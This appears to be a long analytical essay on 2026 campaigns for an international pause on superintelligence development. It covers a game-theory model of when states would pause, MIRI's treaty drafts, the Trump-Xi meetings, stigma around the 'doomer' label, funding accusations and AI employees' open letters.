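The second reply is that neither government wants to lose control of AI. Xi told Trump in November that their countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Chris Hyams, who sits on the board of a political fund that supports limits on AI, argued in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026) that the two countries should make safety a shared priority. But each government can fear losing control and still think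 the other is more likely to lose it. Analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* saw that distrust as a central obstacle.

The third reply is that governments can track and limit computing power. Developers need many thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model, so governments that track the chips could detect a large secret project. The United States can also limit how many chips China gets. In November, Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was the H200, which he called Nvidia's second tier. If China has much less computing power, it will probably take longer to overtake the United States during a pause, so American leaders would have time to notice cheating and respond.

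This reply may get weaker with time. Bessent said that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind", but he had a motive to think so because he was defending the restrictions. Better training methods could also let developers do more with fewer chips. The restrictions can also make a treaty harder to get. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, that Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions in kind. Xi has little reason to let Americans count China's chips if he thinks they will use the count to keep China behind.

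### When a country might pause for its own sake

Roussel and colleagues questioned the assumption that a country always gains by racing. They asked how bad a loss of control would have to be before a state chose to pause out of self-interest, whereas the two-company game described earlier had fixed payoffs.

In their model, each of two states either races towards superintelligence or pauses. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and ranges from 0 (both get the same payoff) to 1 (the rival gets nothing). A winner that paused never loses control, but one that raced has a 15% chance of doing so, in which case both states get −*C*. When *C* is 1, losing control is as bad as winning safely is good.

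The model also includes the leader's head start, Δ, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, σ. If both states choose the same policy, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ))

Two equal states therefore each have a 50% chance of winning. Suppose the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1. If a state races while its rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 82%. Racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), compared with 0.5 for pausing, so pausing is better once *C* is above about 1.6. If the rival races, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of winning, so pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.9. For equal states, these two thresholds produce three of the paper's four "worlds".

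| Cost of losing control (*C*) | What two equal states do | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, and otherwise both race | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses even if the other races | Safe Harmony |

The fourth world, Subversion, expresses the objection about China mathematically. If the leader would have a 95% chance of winning a race between the two states, then by the same formulas it would pause at almost any value of *C*, while the state behind would race unless *C* was above about 3.9. A mutual pause is easier when the winner's advantage is lower. If *W* is 0.7 instead of 1, equal states need a *C* of only about 0.8 to keep to a pause that both have started.

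These thresholds look low to anyone who thinks extinction would be far worse than losing a race. But leaders may not believe the risk is as high as 15%. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure partly from surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. They acknowledge that typical estimates for extinction itself are nearer 5%. At a 5% risk, equal states would need a *C* above 2.9, rather than 1.6, for a mutual pause to hold.

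The model's "pause" is also milder than what protesters want. One of the two states still wins when both pause, so pausing here means developing superintelligence slowly and safely. The paper assumes that this care removes all risk, which many campaigners would dispute. It also leaves out secret cheating and treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses once. The paper lists several of these simplifications. It had not been through peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group.

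The paper cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that followed as evidence that leaders increasingly fear a loss of control. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The safer conclusion is that racing is in a country's interest only under certain assumptions, which campaigners can try to change. Talk of extinction did badly in tests with the public, but it may be more useful with presidents, because their estimate of *C* could decide whether they pause.

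### Treaties on paper

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has done some of the most detailed work on an international halt. In 2025, its researchers Barnett and Scher proposed in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments first build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to stop frontier development if they ever decide to. A halt could follow, and they thought it might have to last for decades. Separating the two steps is sensible, because a government that doubts the danger might still want the ability to stop. Barnett and Scher admitted that their plan would be difficult to carry out and would delay the benefits of AI.

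In May 2026, MIRI published a draft international agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, according to La Nación. Under that treaty, most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let inspectors check, while five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The treaty is a good precedent for inspections, and both agreements depend on tracking something difficult to make, enriched uranium for the treaty and advanced chips for MIRI's draft.

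The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent in other ways. It let the nuclear powers keep their weapons, whereas an AI treaty would have to restrain the leading countries first. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before testing its first bomb. The world has survived these four exceptions, but someone who believes that a single superintelligence would kill everyone can't accept even one.

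Rufo Guerreschi also wants a treaty, and his Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is trying to get one by persuading about a dozen people who might influence Trump. The coalition is named after a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. Lobbying so few people avoids the problem of mobilising the public against an abstract danger, but if Trump changed his mind or left office, there would be no movement to keep pushing for the treaty.

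### The November rallies and the Shenzhen meeting

On 14 November 2026, Stop the AI Race held rallies in about 20 cities, including San Francisco, Paris, Montreal and Berlin. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, attended one in Washington. The protesters wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence when they met in Shenzhen five days later. The demand named two people and a date, which made it easier to understand than an appeal to every state in the United Nations.

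Most of the protesters had little influence over either man. Trump doesn't depend on French marchers' votes, and AFP's reports mentioned no rallies in Chinese cities. Clémence Peyrot, who runs the French group Pause IA, told AFP that only a treaty between states could stop the race and that companies could not be trusted to keep people safe. Protesters in Paris might have had a more achievable demand if they had asked the French government to propose talks.

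Turnout was small, but Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley, was not discouraged. She compared the protest to a whisper that would become loud if enough people joined in. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares's book have tried a more cautious method, asking people for a conditional pledge to march in Washington. They will hold the march only if 100,000 people pledge, because they think a small march can send the wrong message. The web page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target.

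Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. At their earlier meetings, they had agreed to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September, they decided to create a channel for talking about AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

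Bessent said that this time Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but gave no details of what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

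None of this met the protesters' demand. A rule about military decisions limits how armies use AI, and both countries could obey it while training ever more capable models. The language could also mislead people, because Trump and his officials say "super intelligence" when they mean AI in general. A promise of guardrails on super intelligence could therefore be about almost anything, though it may sound like a step towards the ban protesters want.

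The guardrails were still a change for Trump, who had long insisted that regulation would help China win. "Problem is, it may be too super," he told reporters. There is no evidence that the rallies influenced him. AI was already on the leaders' agenda in September, when the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) linked AI's prominence there to worries about catastrophe.

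Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Even if they agreed on a pause there, a treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the United States Senate, and Democrats had just won control of both chambers of Congress. The Senate vote is an obstacle for Trump, but it gives American volunteers a more reachable target. A volunteer in Ohio, for example, can put more pressure on the state's two senators than on Xi.

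## The "doomer" label and the cost of joining

Someone who asks a senator for a pause treaty or invites a colleague to a march may be called a "doomer", a label, usually meant as an insult, for anyone who thinks AI may destroy humanity. A person can agree with everything the campaigners say about the danger and still decline to join because they don't want the label.

### Where the word came from

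By 2008, people on internet forums about the end of cheap oil were using "doomer" for those who expected society to collapse when supplies ran short, and some called themselves doomers. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon "Doomer", a man in his twenties with a dark beanie and a cigarette who had stopped trying. The word reached a wider public in 2019, when the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected to "doomist" climate writing because he thought it led to inaction, just as denial did.

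AI researchers had long swapped estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. The phrase became widely known in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and people with high estimates came to be called "doomers". The label had no agreed threshold. One writer had assumed it meant a probability of 80% or more, then asked a few people at a party and got several other definitions.

*What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three meanings: someone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to make sacrifices to prevent it, someone who thinks it is highly probable, and someone who thinks it is inevitable. The first group includes the heads of some AI companies. Fortune (2026) defined the term more broadly, as the belief that unconstrained AI will eventually do humanity more harm than good, a view that someone worried only about jobs could hold.

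David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's AI adviser, has done a lot to popularize the word "doomer". He announced in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that five American companies were competing vigorously, so no single model was likely to dominate. Pause campaigners fear that competition, so his argument would not reassure them. Critics on the left use the word too. Salon (2024) applied it to people it blamed for starting the AI race, and also described "accelerationists", who want AI as soon as possible and sometimes compare slowing it down to murder.

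Few people in AI have adopted the label. Liron Shapira called his podcast Doom Debates, but most people called doomers seem to describe themselves differently. When "AI pessimist" was suggested as a replacement, a person who used "doomer" replied that it was still the most descriptive word available, and offered to switch if the doomers could agree on another.

### Three accusations in one word

People who call someone a doomer may mean that the person is irrational. An essay on Just Tech, a site run by the Social Science Research Council, compares AI doomers with religious leaders who predicted the end of the world, and recommends a Wikipedia list of more than 200 such predictions. But nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the past failures are weak evidence about whether the next prediction is wrong. The list is a better argument against people who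 feel certain or who name a year. If a campaigner says that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't, critics will bring up the mistake against other campaigners for a long time.

"Doomer" can also mean someone who has given up, as the man in the cartoon had. That meaning fits protesters badly, since a person who thought extinction inevitable would have no reason to ask for a pause. Formosa Deportiva quoted Maxime Fournes of PauseAI as hoping that "we could actually survive this situation". Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who filmed Pull the Plug's protest at the Nvidia dinner, wanted to show people that they didn't have to feel powerless. But she also said it was easy to fall into a spiral of thinking it was too late, so even people who resist fatalism are at risk of it.

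The third accusation is that doomers belong to a strange or self-interested group. Its usual target is effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do the most good they can. Some of its members give priority to preventing human extinction. Evidence about the danger of AI can't refute this accusation because the accusation is about the doomers themselves.

These accusations don't fit together well, since someone who spreads fear for money is neither irrational nor resigned to dying. But a listener can conclude that doomers are people to avoid without working out which accusation the speaker means.

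### How a label could keep someone at home

Stigma by association is the loss of standing people suffer because of their links to a discredited group. Erving Goffman called it "courtesy stigma" in 1963 and had in mind people such as the relatives of prisoners. A civil servant who joins a march about data centres might similarly worry that her colleagues will think she expects the apocalypse.

People may also expect ridicule from strangers. At the London march in November 2026, a 33-year-old protester called Chris told a reporter, "I know it sounds very crazy and very science fiction", according to Yeni Şafak. He then pointed out that many experts were giving the same warning, but soon repeated that it sounded "incredibly science fiction", just before saying that AI could extinguish human life. Chris was committed enough to spend part of his weekend protesting, so less committed people presumably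 feel the embarrassment more. Two other marchers, Josh and Alastair, talked about extinction without apologising.

The professional risk is easiest to see inside the AI companies. The Hill reported that in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter asking for the freedom to criticise their employers, six of them anonymously. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. Fear of a lawsuit is different from fear of being called a "doomer", though either could keep someone silent. One British activist believes that many people close to power accept the danger but can't say so without losing influence. He may be right, but it is hard to know how many people are hiding their opinions.

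Finally, sympathisers may not realise how many others agree with them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much this can matter. Imagine 100 people in a square. One will protest whatever happens, another will join if one person is already protesting, another if two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, and eventually all 100 are protesting. Now suppose the second person wants to see two protesters before joining. The first person then protests alone. An observer would think the two crowds had completely different opinions, even though the only difference is that one person was slightly less willing to join.

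Misjudging public opinion could have the same effect as that one change. In 2022, Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber found that 66% to 80% of Americans supported several major climate policies, but that Americans on average guessed only 37% to 43% did. If people make a similar mistake about AI, campaigners could recruit some of them just by publicising polls. They would need to choose the polls carefully, because people who support regulating AI may not support a pause.

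Employees at rival AI companies have used this reasoning. In 2026, hundreds of staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter about military uses of AI. They accused officials of dividing the companies by making each fear that the others would give in. They wrote that the tactic "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*).

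### Experiments with unpopular activists

In 2013, the psychologist Nadia Bashir and her colleagues published five studies of why people who agree with a cause avoid its activists. Students in Canada and Americans recruited online saw typical feminists and environmentalists as militant, eccentric and unhygienic, according to *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* (Jarrett, 2014).

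The team then tested whether this stereotype weakened the activists' message. University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013) describes several of the experiments.

| Participants | What they read | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| 62 undergraduates, 45 of them women | A profile of a typical feminist, an atypical feminist, or a student whose feminism the profile left out | Her perceived traits, and whether participants wanted to associate with her |
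| 89 undergraduates | A similar profile of a journalist, then an article on women's rights that she had supposedly written | Agreement with 22 statements about what they intended to do for gender equality |
| 140 Americans online | The same kind of material, about an environmentalist | Intentions to help the environment |

In one version, the typical feminist went to rallies while the atypical one raised money at social events. All the students read the same article, but those who thought the typical feminist had written it were less inclined to act on women's rights than those who thought someone else had. The study with an environmentalist found the same pattern. Participants saw the typical activist as more militant and eccentric, and in the environmental study they also didn't want to associate with him. Both reactions were associated with weaker intentions to act.

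The result is discouraging for pause campaigns because going to rallies was part of what made an activist "typical". But the samples were small, and most participants in the feminism studies were students. The rallies may also have put participants off for reasons unrelated to the stereotype. A later study by Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel, described by SPSP (an American society of psychologists), found that stereotypes of activists vary and that some are positive. People may see a nurse who marches for a pause quite differently from a software engineer who does.

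Bashir's team measured what people intended to do, so their work can't show whether the word "doomer" keeps anyone away from a march. Researchers could test that by surveying a city for people who want AI development to slow down and inviting them all to the same real march a month later. Half the invitations would include a news report that called the marchers "AI doomers", and the other half would include the same report with "people worried about AI" instead. Researchers could also tell a random half of each group how many of their neighbours agreed with them. Marchers would scan a code on arrival so the researchers could count who came.

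Such an experiment would have to be large. If 2% of people attended after the neutral report and 1% after the one about doomers, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That helps explain why psychologists usually ask about intentions.

### Should AI safety keep away from activism?

Some people who want a pause think PauseAI makes one less likely. One critic argued that activists who damage paintings and block roads have taught the public to distrust anyone who looks like an activist. The critic acknowledged that PauseAI does neither, but said its placards and chants make people associate AI safety with those who do. When asked for evidence, the critic admitted to having only an impression. Another critic compared AI policy to a professional football match and PauseAI to a beginner who wanders onto the pitch, forcing the professionals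 to spend their energy preventing own goals.

A British PauseAI activist replied that Britain usually has a large demonstration every week, and that people mostly judge protesters by whether they agree with them. The people he met thought PauseAI was naïve, raised technical objections, or wrongly believed that Elon Musk was paying for it, but nobody seemed to think it was evil. He had also heard that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important.

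The critics and the activist may be thinking of different audiences. A minister's adviser might find a chant embarrassing, while the minister would like to know that voters care. The experiments on extreme protest don't settle the matter, because their participants read about vandalism and blocked highways rather than people with placards.

Many critics also want campaigners to start with jobs or deepfakes and mention extinction later, once people are listening. The message tests support this, since extinction did badly in both tests that asked about action. But one PauseAI organiser who had believed in this approach abandoned it after about a year. He had persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI, with some 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but he could find no response. Campaigns about copyright also got little attention. He now thinks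 extinction should come first in everything PauseAI does, including its protest about Google DeepMind's broken promises.

One failed Facebook post is weak evidence against two surveys. Artists may have ignored PauseAI because they had never heard of it. But honesty is another argument for plain speaking. A volunteer who joined because of copyright and learned months later that the organisers mainly feared extinction might reasonably feel misled, and her case would give critics who suspect a hidden agenda a real example.

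Speaking plainly about extinction might also reduce the stigma. In Granovetter's square, each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. When campaigners avoid the subject to seem respectable, people like Chris have to bring it up alone.

### Who is paying for the fear?

In November 2025, Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She traced much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and put the total at more than $1 billion. She concluded that the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China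 thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

The donors exist, but much of their money paid for something other than publicity. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, has paid for technical research on making AI safe, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks. The poll also doesn't show that propaganda caused the difference between China and the United States, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a technology their government promotes.

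Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a better objection. He told Roytburg that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears that billionaires talk about. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* cites a study in which 71% of Americans expected AI to cause job losses. If Sacks were right, donors who spent heavily on warnings about extinction would have made the public worry about employment instead. Adelstein also pointed out that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

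Others have directed the accusation at the marchers. The conservative blogger Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, put "protests" in quotation marks when she wrote about San Francisco. But T-shirts don't show that a protest was manufactured, and a crowd hired by wealthy donors would probably have been larger than a few dozen people.

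Campaigners could still do more to answer the charge. Pull the Plug's organisers said that an anonymous person in the AI industry was backing the group, according to Formosa Deportiva. A group that wants the public to decide how companies use AI invites suspicion if it keeps its funder secret, though the donor may have a good reason for secrecy, such as keeping their job.

Sacks has also accused the companies of self-interest. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes him accusing Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and presents this as a claim that the company was seeking influence over the rules. An established company can profit from regulation that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, but it would find it much harder to profit from a pause that stopped its own next model. The accusation of self-interest is therefore a stronger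 argument against some kinds of licensing than against pause campaigns.

### Does talk of extinction help the industry?

Some critics on the left think doomers are useful to the companies they fear. Salon accused the loudest doomers of doing more than most to start the AI race and keep it going. Much of this is true. Several founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried that AI could be dangerous and decided to build it more carefully than others would. But this is a criticism of their decision, which pause campaigners also think was a mistake.

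internetofbugs, in *AI Doomer Doublethink*, explains how fear can turn into an argument for speed. If only a superintelligence can defend us against another superintelligence, and nobody can stop all the research, then "our side" had better build one first. The companies become heroes, and the harm they do along the way becomes a necessary cost. Pause campaigners reject the premise that nobody can stop the research. Anyone who accepts their description of the danger but not their hope of a treaty, however, might well end up supporting the race.

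Another criticism is that talk of extinction distracts from present injustice. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), examines 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro argue that the field has decided whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. They quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

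The figure of eight papers is less striking than it looks, because Silva and Oduro had language models put each paper into a single category and defined AI ethics to include research on discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would have counted as ethics even if it also had a lot to do with safety. Their study also covers researchers, who may have quite different priorities from protesters. Even so, safety research has grown, and the attitude they object to does exist. Tegmark was right that the dead have no other problems, but that doesn't mean a man whom the police wrongly arrested because of faulty software should wait for help.

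Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that hearing about extinction doesn't make people care less about immediate harms. That is reassuring about the public, but it doesn't show how funders divide their money or whom politicians invite to meetings. Irreplaceable tries to avoid choosing between the two concerns. On the web page for its October walkout, it accuses AI companies of stealing people's work, destroying jobs and spying on communities, and quotes insiders who fear that AI could kill everyone.

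### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an appeal to the American government by employees of AI companies, came out on 28 July with more than 1,100 signatures. The signers warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and wanted tools for pacing it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among them, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

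Far more people signed in 2026 than the 13 who signed in 2024, which suggests that people inside the companies can now talk about losing control of AI without much embarrassment. But the 2024 signers criticised their employers, while the 2026 signers asked the government for help. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both made supportive statements. An Anthropic employee risked very little by signing a letter that the chief executive had also signed. Staff at Meta, which declined to comment, had less protection, though the chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory signed.

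The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. Fortune (2026) called it careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, who admired the letter, pointed out that it avoided words like "pause" and "shutdown" and did not spell out the full existential threat. People could therefore sign without taking a position on extinction. This was sensible if the aim was to collect signatures, but it means the letter doesn't show how many employees would publicly endorse what the marchers say.

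John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who signed the letter, thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A researcher who had worried privately could now see that over a thousand people in the industry were worried, and that those people could see this too. In Granovetter's terms, people in the square could now see how many others were ready to move, at least as far as signing a letter.

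Stronger evidence came in September, the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Leo Gao, while still working as a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "i think ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down". Senator Chris Murphy said the companies were in "a blind race to build a death machine first". A few years earlier, both men might have expected to be mocked. Irreplaceable put both statements on the page for its walkout.

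### Do respectable supporters help the marchers?

A coalition like Irreplaceable's lets people join without becoming "doomers". A nurse can walk out with her union, or a student over the climate. Genevieve Morrison, who organised the walkout at the Colorado School of Mines, told Denver7 about cheating, climate justice and classmates who had studied coding for four years and might not find work. In Boston, organisers talked to Boston 25 News about jobs, privacy and safety. Neither report quotes anyone on extinction, so the walkout may have avoided the stigma more than it reduced it. But Stop the AI Race was also a partner, so at least one group of street protesters did gain respectable allies.

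The employees' letter has helped organisers less. Seven weeks after its release, only dozens of people joined the march past OpenAI and Anthropic that Africanews covered. An employee who had signed the letter and came to show support would have found that the protesters wanted him to resign. Organisers who want such employees to come could start by inviting one to speak.

The surge in volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI also came with Coxon's blunt warning, not with the careful letter. His post had a far larger audience and a more dramatic story than the letter, so its plain language may not have caused the surge. Still, nothing about the surge suggests that campaigners need to sound as cautious as the letter to attract volunteers.

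The letter may be more useful to people who lobby. Soon after it appeared, one supporter encouraged Americans to email their representatives about it and told them not to worry much about the details, because a staffer would probably record only that one more person favoured regulating AI. If so, people who want a pause would be counted together with people who want only the tools for one. That helps campaigners show that constituents are concerned, but a senator couldn't tell from the total how many wanted a pause.
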